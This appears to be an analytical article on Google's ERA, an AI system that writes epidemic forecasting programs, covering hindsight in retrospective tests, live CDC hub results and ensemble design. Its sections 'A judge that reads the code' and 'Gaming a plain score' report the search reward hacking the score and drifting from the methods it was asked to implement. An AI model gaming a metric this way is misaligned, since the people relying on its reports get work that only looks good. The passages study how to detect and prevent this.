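A small revision to the newest figure should not make much difference. Take a state with about 100 admissions and well-calibrated, bell-shaped forecasts with a standard deviation of 20. If an error in the newest figure moves the whole forecast by the same amount, the expected WIS changes as follows:

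| Error in the newest figure | Increase in expected WIS | Relative WIS of a forecaster without the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 admissions | 1% | 0.99 |
| 15 admissions | 28% | 0.78 |
| 30 admissions | 103% | 0.49 |

Errors of 15 or 30 admissions could give ERA a larger lead than it had in the last two groups. Its lead was smaller perhaps because some teams corrected for late reports or relied less on the newest figure. But in the group with revisions of 1 to 5%, ERA led by 8%, and an error of 3 admissions gives an advantage of only 1%.

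Skill could explain the rest of that 8%, but so could other effects of the corrected data. Bracher and Funk sorted the cases by the newest figure only, so older figures in the same state may have changed much more. Trend-following models also magnify small errors, as the fall from 100 to 60 showed. Chance probably plays some part too, because each group has only about 200 to 400 state-weeks, many of them from the same few waves. The re-analysis gives no confidence intervals for the groups.

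Heavily revised weeks may also be unusual in other ways. Many probably fall around the holidays, when admissions also change quickly. If ERA forecasts such periods better than the ensemble does, it would have a larger lead in those weeks even without corrected data.

On the other hand, the tie in the least revised group may be too favorable to ERA. The teams didn't know which early figures would turn out to be accurate, so they had reason to use wider intervals every week, even though these worsen the score when the early figure is right. ERA's programs had less need for wide intervals but still only tied.

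These results leave a fairly wide range of estimates for how ERA would have performed with the data available at the time. It would have roughly matched the ensemble if the least revised cases are the best guide, but it might have kept a lead of 5 to 7% if its gains in the other cases are mostly due to skill. Bracher and Funk consider matching the ensemble impressive in itself, which seems right for a system that wrote its programs without any description of existing forecasting methods.

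New runs on data vintages could narrow the range. Two experiments would separate the effects:

| Data used to choose the programs | Data used to forecast | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Corrected | Google's published result |
| Corrected | Vintages | How the same programs do without corrected inputs |
| Vintages | Vintages | What ERA could have achieved during the season |

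The test in the second row reuses the programs that ERA selected for each window, so it needs no new searches. The test in the third row repeats all 14 searches, which takes about 560 hours of processor time. It is the fairer test of ERA because a search on vintages could find programs that allow for late reports.

Anyone can measure the value of hindsight with even less work by rerunning the hub's flat baseline on the corrected data and comparing its score with that of the original submissions. The baseline follows a fixed method, so any difference would come from the data alone. If the corrected data improved the baseline's score by around 10%, ERA's lead would look much less impressive.

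### The fourteen models

Bracher and Funk examined only Google Retrospective, the season-long record. Their results do not directly apply to the fourteen models that beat the ensemble in April 2025, although those models used the same corrected data.

Hindsight may have helped less in that test. The newest figures for its three rounds covered the weeks ending March 29, April 5 and April 12. Hospitals had 19 to 33 days to correct them by May 1, the date of Google's data set, compared with about four months for figures from December. The rounds also fell outside the holiday season.

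Corrected data alone was not enough to beat the ensemble in April, since Google Retrospective also used it and did 12% worse. But the best of the fourteen models was only 9% better than the ensemble, and many of the others must have been closer to it. Even a modest benefit from the corrected data could have changed how many of them beat the ensemble.

Repeating Bracher and Funk's analysis for these models would be difficult because the test has only 156 state-weeks, or about 31 in each of five equal groups. Running the fourteen programs on the data vintages for those three rounds would be more informative.

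### Hindsight from the language model

Besides data revisions, later information can enter a test through a language model, whose training data may include accounts of a past epidemic. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) addresses this problem in a study that uses a language model to simulate how people respond to COVID-19 in France. The main prompt leaves out calendar dates and describes the virus only in general terms. To test whether it matters if the model recognizes the epidemic, the study compares this prompt with two others. One also removes the country's name and replaces the numbers with descriptions of the level and trend, and the other names the disease, the country and the week.

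ERA is less exposed to this problem because its language model writes a forecasting program and does not make the forecasts itself. Any information it had about the 2024–25 season could affect the forecasts only through the code, for example as a fixed date for the winter peak. People can look for such lines in the programs Google has published, and nobody appears to have reported any.

Web searches carry a similar risk. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested a language model on forecasting questions using search results that were supposed to predate the outcome. Forecasts were graded by Brier score, the squared error of a probability, so lower is better. The model scored 0.108 when the documents strongly or directly revealed later information and 0.24 when they contained none, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

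Some of the ideas for Google's models came from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web, so an article about the season could in principle have influenced those ideas. But the two that succeeded are general techniques that do not depend on knowing what happened in April 2025.

### How to run a sound retrospective test

A retrospective test can still be fair if it recreates what a forecaster had at each deadline. For weekly hospital admissions, this takes five steps:

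1. Obtain the vintage for every round. It should contain only what was public at the Wednesday deadline, including missing reports and early errors.
2. Save these vintages permanently, with their dates, so that other researchers can repeat the test on identical data.
3. Use the vintages to train the programs and choose among them, as well as to make the final forecasts.
4. Score all the models, including the ensemble, against one final data set from a stated date.
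5. Report the results by size of revision, as Bracher and Funk did, so that readers can see whether the gain depends on the quality of the early data.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong, because choosing a program involves two different vintages. Suppose ERA is choosing a program for the round of February 15, 2025. The deadline is February 12, and the newest figures are for the week ending February 8. For each validation round, the program should make its forecast from the data available at that round's own deadline. The outcomes used to score it should come from the February 12 vintage, which leaves some of them out:

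| Validation round | Vintage for the forecast | Weeks that can be scored | Weeks not yet known |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 25 | January 22 | January 25, February 1 and 8 | February 15 |
| February 1 | January 29 | February 1 and 8 | February 15 and 22 |
| February 8 | February 5 | February 8 | February 15 and 22, March 1 |

This also removes the overlap between validation and test weeks in Google's design, but the most recent rounds then provide fewer scores, and those scores rely on figures that hospitals may still revise. A search could ignore the newest outcomes or give them less weight, but it would then react more slowly to changes in the epidemic. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) treats this as an open research problem: how a general forecasting model should use revision history and learn from outcomes that become reliable at different times.

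Final data is a better standard than first reports for the fourth step, because a hospital needs beds for all its patients, including those it reports late. Scoring against first reports would reward models for predicting reporting delays.

Earlier versions of a data set are sometimes unavailable. Before the 2025 season began, the New Zealand forecasters could not measure past revisions because they had only one version of the data for earlier seasons. In such cases, researchers can test how much their results depend on the newest figure by removing it or adding realistic errors to it, but they can't recreate the actual forecasting conditions.

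US COVID-19 data is easier to reconstruct. Bracher and Funk say researchers can retrieve past snapshots from an open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators, which Reinhart and colleagues described in 2021. They also mention EpiBenchmark, a 2026 tool from the Atlantic Coast Center for Infectious Disease Dynamics and Analytics that downloads past snapshots and freezes them for scoring. It is still at version 0.0.1. Anyone using either would need to check that it has the hospital data for every deadline in the test.

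Researchers can check a reconstructed data vintage for hindsight against the hub's archive. The baseline's median forecast is the newest figure available at the time, so its old submissions record that figure for each state and week. If a reconstructed vintage has 100 admissions where the baseline's median forecast was 60, it is probably the wrong vintage.

Economists have used this kind of archive for much longer. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia maintains a Real-Time Data Set that records how agencies revised economic statistics as they received more information. The San Francisco Fed (2025) used it to examine whether falling survey response rates were making early figures less reliable.

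Real-time forecasting removes the need for data vintages and also keeps hindsight out of the test's design. Bracher and Funk recommend submitting real-time forecasts to the hub where possible, as Martinson and colleagues did with a later version of ERA in 2025–26.

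## Testing in real time: the 2025–26 season

In 2025–26, Google's team used a revised version of ERA to submit weekly forecasts of hospital admissions for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) to the CDC's forecast hubs. Martinson and colleagues report that these forecasts "consistently matched or outperformed" the hubs' ensembles, a statement that covers all three diseases together. Bracher and Funk, who reject Google's claim for 2024–25, note that the model topped the leaderboard for each disease.

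### What a deadline rules out

Teams that submit live forecasts on a Wednesday evening all work from the same early hospital reports, which are often incomplete. In mid-October 2026, CDC listed 33 of the 52 jurisdictions as having complete data from fewer than 80% of their hospitals for the newest week. ERA's programs did not have to work with such gaps in the 2024–25 test.

In *season summary 2025*, Delphi scored one of its influenza models for 2024–25, then scored it again using the latest version of the data, which included later corrections. This improved the score by about 20%, with almost all of the improvement coming while admissions were rising or near their peak. The result is for a single influenza model, so it can't be applied directly to COVID-19, but the improvement is nearly twice ERA's reported lead.

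The deadline also rules out other kinds of hindsight. The test weeks have not happened yet, so no program can score well in validation because it happens to suit them, and a language model's training data cannot include reports about them. Google also has to commit to its forecasts in advance, whereas in the April 2025 test it could score 50 models and count the winners afterwards.

A live test does leave a team free to change its method during the season. Delphi calls its own entry "a moving target".

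### The COVID-19 results

Google Research (2026) wrote in April that it had joined the COVID-19 hub late in 2025 and had since performed "at or near the top" of the public leaderboard. In May, Dorfman and Brenner ranked Google first for accuracy averaged over the season. Their chart sets the CDC ensemble's relative WIS at 1, so Google's score must be below 1. But the ranking doesn't show the size of the lead, and "matched or outperformed" is consistent with a lead of either 2% or 15%.

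The COVID-19 field was fairly small. Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026) lists 20 models for the year to February 2026: the hub's ensemble and baseline, Google's entry, and 17 others, five of them from the CDC's forecasting center.

Google's record covers roughly half a year, but its starting point is unclear. The name of Google's entry, Google_SAI-Ensemble, already appears in NFIDD's data for the summer of 2025, several months before Google says it joined. The earlier forecasts may come from a different version of the system, so anyone who calculates a score from the hub's archive should report those rounds separately.

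COVID-19 admissions were also low for part of this period. For the week ending April 4, 2026, CDC received reports of 1,800 admissions nationwide, or about 35 per jurisdiction. The ensemble's 95% prediction interval for two weeks later was 910 to 3,000, so even the national forecast was quite uncertain relative to its size.

Google's 2025–26 ranking uses the WIS of log-transformed values, which gives quiet weeks like these more weight than they had in the *Nature* paper. Google measured the 11% lead from 2024–25 in admissions, so that figure is not on the same scale as the 2025–26 results.

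Neither of Google's posts reports interval coverage, so they don't show whether its intervals were too narrow, a common problem among COVID-19 forecasters. In 2024–25, Delphi found that the teams' 95% intervals tended to contain too few outcomes.

Nicholas Reich, a consultant on Google's project and a co-author of the study, created the public leaderboards for COVID-19 and influenza. He has long led forecast-hub work. In the talk *The computational science of infectious disease forecasting*, Reich (2021) traced his group's work at the University of Massachusetts Amherst back to 2011 and named the CDC among its collaborators. The university also enters its own models in the hubs, so Google's forecasts compete with those of Reich's colleagues.

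This overlap matters less because the ranking doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. The hub stores every submission with a time stamp, and the WIS follows a fixed formula, so other researchers can recalculate the results. An official evaluation of the COVID-19 forecasts would still be useful, but as of early December 2026 the CDC does not appear to have published one for the 2025–26 season.

### From one program to an ensemble

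For each part of the 2024–25 season, ERA used the single program with the best validation score, while the 2025–26 system combines the forecasts of several generated models. Bracher and Funk say the success in 2025–26 does not contradict their findings about 2024–25, both because of this change and because a model's performance relative to other models can vary a lot over time.

Combining programs reduces the risk of relying on one that was merely lucky in validation. How much it helps depends on whether the programs make the same mistakes. Suppose ten equally good programs have errors with a standard deviation of 20 admissions, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. The average of their forecasts then has an error with a standard deviation of

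20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/10)

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average's error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19.1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 10.6 | 47% |

Ten versions of the same gradient boosting model would probably rank near the top of this table, but an ensemble that combines epidemic equations, seasonal averages and machine learning should do better, even if some of its members are a little less accurate. Martinson and colleagues say their models use diverse methods.

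For influenza, Delphi's public *Recent scores* include two Google entries, Google_SAI-FluEns and Google_SAI-FluBoostQR. Judging by their names, the first is an ensemble and the second a single boosting model. Comparing their scores on the same rounds should give a first indication of how much the ensemble adds, although the two may differ in other ways.

The benchmark CDC ensemble combines all eligible submissions, normally including Google's. Because the ensemble is the median of about a dozen COVID-19 forecasts, adding one changes it only slightly. But including Google's forecast moves the ensemble closer to it, so Google's lead would probably be slightly larger against an ensemble of the other teams alone.

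### A judge that reads the code

Searching for a lower score can turn a program into something quite different from its description. In the *Nature* experiments, a program described as a neural network became a standard gradient boosting model, and people noticed only when they read the finished code. The 2025–26 system includes an automated judge that checks during the search whether a program still follows the theory it is meant to implement.

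A rewrite of a program that should use a renewal equation might drop the equation and carry last week's admissions forward. In a quiet period that could well lower the WIS, so a search guided only by the score would keep the change. A judge can reject it because the program no longer contains the required equation.

This check helps the ensemble as well as the documentation. Without it, searches that start from different theories could all drift toward the method that best suits the validation weeks, and their errors would become more alike. A health department also needs to know what a model assumes. If the department believes a forecast accounts for immunity when the code ignores it, it may trust the forecast in the wrong situations.

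Martinson and colleagues tested the judge in ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see its effect. They conclude that the judge keeps the code faithful to complex theories. However, if a theory poorly describes how a disease spreads, enforcing it could make the forecasts worse.

The ablations used past data, but this is less of a problem than in the comparison with the CDC ensemble. They compare versions of ERA that run on the same corrected data, so much of the advantage of hindsight cancels out. Some of it may remain if one version relies more on the newest figures.

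### Gaming a plain score

The ablations also showed that the choice of score affects whether ERA learns to forecast or finds a shortcut. Martinson and colleagues concluded from them that log-scale targets prevent reward hacking.

The weighted interval score (WIS) is a proper score, but a search adds up errors over a limited set of states and weeks and keeps the program with the lowest total. With a plain WIS, a rewritten program can lower the total by reducing a few very large errors while making many small ones worse.

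As a hypothetical example, a program is scored on six validation weeks, including a holiday week with twice the usual admissions. A rewrite adds a rule that fits the holiday week closely but worsens the forecasts for the other five.

| | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Error in each of five ordinary weeks (100 admissions) | 25 | 29 |
| Error in the holiday week (200 admissions) | 70 | 40 |
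| Mean error in admissions | 32.5 | 30.8 |
| Mean relative error | 26.7% | 27.5% |

The new program is 5% better when error is measured in admissions, so the search would build on it. But it is worse in five of the six weeks, and its one improvement may come from a rule that will never fit another week. The original program has lower relative error, which the log scale roughly measures. The same problem can occur across large and small states.

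Many such changes can accumulate over thousands of rewrites. A log-scale target reduces their benefit because it limits how much any single state or week can contribute to the total. A program can still fit the validation weeks by chance, since a rule can fit six weeks equally well on either scale.

### RSV and the shortage of past data

US hospitals have had to report RSV admissions only since November 2024. When the 2025–26 season began, a forecasting program had about one winter of complete RSV reporting to train on, whereas the COVID-19 data went back to 2020. Martinson and colleagues report that their system successfully handled this shortage of past data, which forecasters call a cold start.

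A single past season gives methods that rely on the calendar very little data. The seven-week window in Delphi's seasonal models yields only seven values per state, far too few to estimate an outcome with a 1% chance. Pooling all 52 jurisdictions would give 364 values, but many of them come from the same wave.

Forecasters can also make up for the shortage of data by using related records. For influenza, Delphi adds records of flu-like illness going back to 2000 and adjusts for their different scale. Another option is to use epidemic theory. A renewal equation limits the curves a program can produce, so the program has less to learn from past winters than one that must find the shape of an epidemic in the data. ERA's judge may be most valuable when data are scarce, because validation scores from only one winter are a poor guide to which programs are sound.

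The evidence on accuracy is weaker for RSV than for the other two diseases. In April 2026, Google Research wrote that RSV had no public leaderboard and that its internal analyses showed similarly strong performance. Three weeks later, Dorfman and Brenner referred to public CDC leaderboards for all three viruses. Unless an RSV leaderboard opened in those three weeks, the RSV ranking is based on Google's own scoring.

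### The CDC's influenza evaluation

The best independent evidence is for influenza. The CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), published on September 30, covers up to 27 weekly rounds of forecasts from November 22, 2025 to May 20, 2026. Thirty-four teams submitted 53 models. The CDC ranked the 39 that supplied at least 75% of the forecasts, and its own ensemble came seventh.

Google announced on the same day that it had come first. Zahra Shamsi, one of the leaders of Google's forecasting project, attributes the ranking to the CDC in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (2026). The CDC lists Google's entry among its contributors as Google_SAI-FluEns (CDC, *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026*, 2026).

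Six models beat the influenza ensemble that season, so Google's first place out of 39 is more impressive than its win over the ensemble. As in Google's 2024–25 comparison, the ranking includes only models that submitted forecasts regularly. It excludes ten that contributed to the ensemble but missed too many forecasts, among them models from the California health department and the CDC's own forecasting center.

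The CDC's main measure was relative WIS against the baseline. The ensemble was one of 12 models, out of 39 ranked, that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. Many of the other 27 presumably did well on average, but a state health department may care more about these local results than about the national ranking.

The ensemble performed worst around the peak. National admissions began to rise in mid-November and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending December 27. Admissions fell outside both the 50% and 95% prediction intervals during the late-December rise and again during the mid-January decline. Occasional misses are normal, but these came when hospitals most needed accurate forecasts.

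A median ensemble is prone to this kind of error because it forecasts a large change only when most of its models do. Suppose admissions stand at 25,000, and five models forecast 22,000, 24,000, 26,000, 33,000 and 40,000 for the following week. The median is 26,000, only slightly above the current level, even though two of the models forecast a sharp rise.

Individual models often miss turning points too. In the 2024–25 influenza season, errors were about twice as large near the peak as before or after it, and Delphi found that even the better models predicted the decline too early. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that many models predicted hospitalizations for severe respiratory infections would start falling in late January, but the decline began in mid-February. The German ensemble was among the best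 forecasts but did not consistently beat the individual models.

The practical value of Google's lead in influenza depends on when Google gained it. If its model forecast the December surge better than the ensemble, it could help a hospital decide when to open more beds. A lead gained in the spring would be much less useful. Weekly scores would show when Google pulled ahead, and they can be calculated from the forecasts in the hub's archive.

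### How much one season can show

By a rough calculation, the luckiest of 39 equally good models would typically finish the season about 6 percentage points ahead of the average. This assumes, as in the example for April 2025, that luck shifts a model's relative score with a standard deviation of 8 points over any three rounds. A season of 27 rounds has nine three-round blocks, and if they were independent, the standard deviation for the season would be 8/√9, or about 2.7 points.

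The real effect of luck is probably larger, because the blocks are not independent. A small lead over the second-best model would therefore be weak evidence that the leading model is better.

Luck is a much less plausible explanation for first place in two diseases than in one. If all 39 influenza models and all 18 COVID-19 models were equally good, a given team would have about a 1 in 700 chance of coming first in both. The two results are not fully independent, since the same holidays and reporting problems affect both diseases. Still, finishing first in both makes it very likely that Google's system was among the better forecasters that season.

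It is unclear whether Google's system will stay in first place. The top influenza model of 2024–25 was PSI-PROF, from the company Predictive Science. Its mean WIS was 128.6, 9% lower than the ensemble's 140.8, in the public ranking that Delphi cites, but it did not keep first place the following year. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that performance varied from season to season and that no type of model was consistently best.

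The 2025–26 season differed in some ways from earlier ones. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the combined peak of the three diseases was within the expected range, but that the individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected. A model that only repeated the patterns of past winters would have had difficulty predicting this. One season still cannot show how Google's system would perform if a new variant caused a large COVID-19 wave, or if hospital reporting changed substantially.

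Google is taking part in the influenza hub again this winter. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) lists Google_SAI-FluEns among 53 forecasts from 43 groups as of December 2, 2026. It is too early to score the forecasts meaningfully. The ensemble forecasts that admissions will rise, with between 14,200 and 53,300 in the week ending December 19, so the models will soon be tested on the same kind of holiday surge that the ensemble missed a year ago.

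## What automatic model-writing changes in epidemic forecasting

Martinson and colleagues see expert labor as the bottleneck in disease forecasting, because modeling teams have to build and maintain the models by hand. ERA does much of this work. Aygün and colleagues write that it cuts the time needed to explore a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days.

### What the system does and what people still do

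In the 2024–25 COVID-19 project, people did most of the work before and after the search:

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the quantity to forecast and the score | The CDC and the hub's organizers |
| Choosing and preparing the data | Google's researchers |
| Supplying ideas for models | Hub teams, through their public descriptions, and two other Google AI products |
| Filtering the AI products' proposals | Google's researchers |
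| Writing, repairing and tuning the code | ERA |
| Comparing programs on past weeks | ERA, using the chosen score |
| Checking that the code matches its description | Google's experts |

The 2025–26 system automates part of the last task with a judge that reads the code.

Human advice can help ERA write better forecasting programs. On a general forecasting benchmark, ERA had to write one program for 97 data sets. The first search reached an error of 0.82, where 1 is roughly the error of a simple seasonal forecast. The error fell to 0.77 after Google's researchers allowed more configurations and advised ERA to use a software library of public holidays. A forecaster with a few winters' experience of hospital data would probably give the same advice.

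*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that teams with more years of participation tended to be more accurate, although the link was statistically significant in only four of the ten seasons. Experience may improve forecasts, or weaker teams may drop out. Google ranked first in influenza forecasting in 2025–26, its first season, but Nicholas Reich, an experienced forecaster, consulted on its project.

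Checking the code also takes expertise, because a program's score does not show whether it follows the requested method. Google's experts read 33 programs that ERA had written for its cell-biology task and found two that did not follow it. One of them used an entirely different published technique.

People also made the most damaging decision in the 2024–25 test, to use corrected hospital data. ERA could not have discovered the problem, because its programs were scored on the same data. Automating the coding makes such decisions more important, because an automated search will exploit a flaw in the test thousands of times faster than a human team would.

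### Places and diseases without a modeling team

Dorfman and Brenner say that the techniques behind Google's forecasts can easily be applied to other countries and diseases. This is still a prediction, because the forecasts in their post are all for the United States, but other countries and diseases do need more models. Even Germany's 2024–25 project had only one model for forecasting confirmed influenza cases and one for confirmed RSV cases, according to Schienle (2026). In one recent week, the CDC received 13 forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions but only four of emergency department visits, from three groups.

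A few generated models could make a large difference to a health department that has only one model. Such a department has no protection against a coding error or a bad assumption, and no second forecast to help it notice one. Many health departments could afford the computing.

Good data is harder to get than a forecasting program. ERA needs a consistent record of past weeks, and a place without forecasters may also lack a long record or staff who know the data's faults. If a country doubles the number of hospitals that report, admissions appear to double, and ERA's search may keep programs that treat the increase as an epidemic wave. Someone who knows about the reporting change has to correct the data.

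A new user also needs a way to tell how good the forecasts are. The US hubs provide rival models, a baseline and an archive of past submissions. A country without a hub could start by saving ERA's forecasts every week for a season and comparing them with a flat baseline before relying on them.

### Whether many models from one system add information

Automatic model-writing makes it easy to produce 50 models, but the earlier example with ten programs showed that averaging helps little when their errors are alike. More generally, if N models have the same error variance, σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average's error is

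[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding models shrinks only the part that is divided by N. The table shows what remains of a single model's variance:

| Number of models | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

Two models with a correlation of 0.3 make a better average than 50 models with a correlation of 0.8.

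Human teams' models are already quite similar. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg compared the errors of COVID-19 case forecasts submitted to the US hub from July 2020 to December 2022. The correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three clusters, the average within a cluster was 0.82. They conclude that the ensemble consisted of a few families of models, which mostly used the same surveillance data and a small set of methods.

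The illustration of what independent models could achieve is too optimistic. It assumes 28 models whose errors are each 95% of the baseline's and divides 0.95 by 28 to get 0.03. Averaging independent errors divides the variance by 28, so the typical error falls only by a factor of the square root of 28, to about 0.18 of the baseline's.

Their main argument still holds after this correction. In the hub's first year and a half, the median model's error was 87% of the baseline's and the ensemble's was 66%. Under the formula above, that improvement implies a correlation of about 0.56, close to the 0.60 they measured. The comparison is only rough, because the error figures come from death forecasts and the measured correlation comes from case forecasts.

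Some correlation between the models' errors is unavoidable because their forecasts are all compared with the same outcome. A new variant that nobody expected, for example, adds a similar error to every model's forecast.

In the *Nature* experiments, the same language model wrote all of ERA's forecasting programs, which also shared data and validation rounds. Aygün and colleagues measured how much the programs differed by converting each one into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content, then comparing the lists. The programs formed clusters by method, so ERA did write different kinds of code.

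Different programs can produce the same errors. A gradient boosting program and an autoregressive program that both start from last week's admissions will both go wrong if that figure is wrong. So the variety of methods in Google's 2025–26 ensemble doesn't show that its members make different errors. Running the published programs from the *Nature* experiments on the same weeks would show how correlated their errors are.

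There is some evidence that searches converge on similar methods when nobody specifies one. When Google ran a separate search for each of 92 data sets from the general forecasting benchmark, the resulting programs converged strongly on gradient boosting and on methods that combine models or split a series into components. The judge in the 2025–26 system should help prevent this convergence.

It may be better to search directly for programs that improve the ensemble. Suppose the ensemble's errors have a standard deviation of 20 admissions, and the hub averages the ensemble's forecast with a new model's. If the new model is just as accurate and its errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the ensemble's, the standard deviation falls to 19.5. If the new model's errors are 20% larger but have a correlation of only 0.3 with the ensemble's, it falls to 17.8.

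Dudley and Eisenberg recommend rewarding this kind of contribution, and ERA is well suited to doing so because it can work with any numerical score. Google could score each program by the WIS of the whole ensemble with that program included. But the correlations may change in the next wave, so a program that adds useful information in one season may not in another.

If Google submitted fourteen generated models separately to a hub with 13 other forecasts, its models would be the majority, and the ensemble's unweighted median would largely reflect one system. Google avoids this by combining its models before submission.

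### Failure when the epidemic changes quickly

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Johansson 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. Most models beat a naive baseline overall but did worst when cases were rising or falling rapidly. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% prediction intervals. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated failures of this kind.

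Hospital admissions may be easier to forecast than cases, because a rise in cases often gives some warning. But the problem also occurs in forecasts of other measures and outside the pandemic. Schienle reports that the German forecasts for 2024–25 were well calibrated overall, yet many models predicted curves that were too flat around the peak.

A search for the best average score can make this worse. In the earlier example, the narrow forecast scored better than the wide one in quiet weeks but worse in volatile weeks, when its 95% intervals would contain only 67% of the outcomes, compared with 92% for the wide forecast. The narrow forecast still has the better average unless more than about 40% of the weeks are volatile, so ERA would keep it in most seasons.

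A program that widened its intervals at the first signs of change would get a better WIS than both forecasts. ERA is unlikely to find such a program with only six recent validation rounds, so adding rounds from the start of several past waves would help.

Google should select those validation rounds by what forecasters knew at the time, for example by using all weeks after two successive rises in admissions. Some of those rises would have faded, so the score would also penalize false alarms. If Google validated only on weeks that turned out to precede a surge, a program that predicted a surge every week would score best.

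ERA's COVID-19 programs in the *Nature* paper could not respond to a new variant until it had put people in hospital. No choice of score could fix this, because the programs lacked earlier information about the variant. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (2026) instead combines Google search trends with epidemiological data to predict when outbreaks will begin and peak in each US state. A health department could use these predictions of timing alongside a forecast of how many people will be admitted.

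### Two other automated systems

Two systems published in 2026 automate other parts of the work:

| | ERA in 2025–26 | EpiEvolve | EpiGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it automates | Writing forecasting programs | Learning from past forecast errors | Collecting data, choosing a model and issuing warnings |
| What the test scored | Quantiles | One of five trend categories | One number per week |
| Test | Live submissions | Replay of 2021–22 | Last fifth of each past series |
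| Handling of data revisions | Real-time data | No vintages described | No vintages described |

In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address sudden change with a system that uses a language model to forecast whether COVID-19 hospitalizations in a state will rise or fall, and how strongly. The model stays fixed, but each week the system records how its forecasts turned out, writes a short explanation of each result and turns recurring errors into rules. It then adds relevant cases and rules to later prompts.

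For Florida in mid-June 2022, soon after the BA.5 variant appeared, the language model alone predicted a stable trend. The full system correctly predicted a moderate increase. It had a rule that hospitalizations tend to rise moderately if a new variant is emerging, the recent trend looks stable, and fewer than 75% of people are vaccinated.

Over 81 weekly rounds in 50 states, EpiEvolve chose the right category 62.9% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the language model alone. After a new variant took over, EpiEvolve took an average of two weeks to return to its normal accuracy for that period, while the language model alone took five. These results suggest that a record of recent mistakes helps a forecaster adapt.

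The comparison with the CDC ensemble is much less convincing. The ensemble scored 32.5% overall but 13.9% during the BA.5 wave, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five categories. Lu and colleagues converted each of the ensemble's 23 quantiles into a category and took the most common one. The ensemble was not designed to predict categories, and part of its poor score probably comes from the conversion.

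The forecasts may also have benefited from hindsight. The test releases each week's outcomes only after that week's forecasts are made, which prevents one kind of leakage. But its language model, Qwen3, came out in 2025, so its training data may well include accounts of the 2021–22 waves. The comparison with the language model alone is fairer, since both versions rely on the same training data.

Bracher and Funk cite EpiEvolve as one of several AI projects that use forecast hubs as a case study, but they did not test it. They warn that retrospective studies of this kind regularly fail to reconstruct the data forecasters had at the time.

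*EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for places and diseases that have no modeling team. The platform monitors official sources, selects from more than 30 existing forecasting models the one with the lowest error over the latest four weeks, and then issues one of four risk levels. If a disease has too few past observations, the platform gives a written assessment and a risk level but no numerical forecast. This is a sensible limit, and users of ERA might need it too.

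The test covers five Chinese series of respiratory infections and ten notifiable diseases in the United States. EpiGuard's errors were about 10% lower than those of the best competing system on the Chinese data and 14% lower on the US data. Always using one model, Toto 2.0, would have given a slightly lower error than EpiGuard on the Chinese data (1.34 against 1.38) but a slightly higher one on the US data (0.94 against 0.90). Four weeks is a short period for choosing among 30 models, so some of the choices probably reflect luck.

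EpiGuard detects when an agency revises old figures and records when it retrieved the data. If it also keeps the earlier values, it could build the archive of past versions of the data needed to test its own forecasts fairly.

### What a lower score is worth to a health department

A better forecast has practical value only if it leads to a better decision. Suppose a hospital considers being one bed short nine times as bad as having one bed empty. Preparing another bed is then worthwhile if the chance of needing it is more than 1 in 10, so the hospital should plan for the 0.9 quantile of forecast demand.

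The WIS equals twice the average of such costs over all 23 quantile levels, if the two costs at each level add up to 1. A lower WIS therefore means better decisions on average across planners with many different costs, but a particular hospital may care about only one or two of the quantile levels.

For example, model E gives a 0.9 quantile of 120 beds and model F gives 140:

| Beds needed | Cost with model E | Cost with model F |
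|---|---|---|
| 100 (ordinary week) | 20 | 40 |
| 135 (surge) | 135 | 5 |

Model F costs this hospital 20 units more than Model E in an ordinary week but saves 130 in a surge week. F is the better choice if more than about 13% of weeks are surge weeks, even if E has the lower average WIS. If the hospital has no extra staff to call in, the two forecasts are worth the same.

Google's reported lead for 2024–25 was 3.2 admissions per forecast. A difference of that size, spread over all the hospitals in a state, would rarely change a staffing plan. The lead of 24 admissions in the December 28 round could matter more, but much of it probably came from corrected data.

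The hub's forecasts cover whole states, but hospitals also need forecasts for their own areas. Johansson found that case forecasts generally improved less on the baseline in smaller jurisdictions such as counties. A state-level ranking may therefore overstate what a local planner would gain.

A health department could measure the benefit directly by writing down, before each season, what forecast would lead it to open beds or postpone surgery. It could then compare the consequences of following Google's model, the CDC ensemble and the flat baseline. Johansson advises decision-makers to use forecasts alongside a broad set of other indicators until forecasts become more reliable in fast-growing waves.
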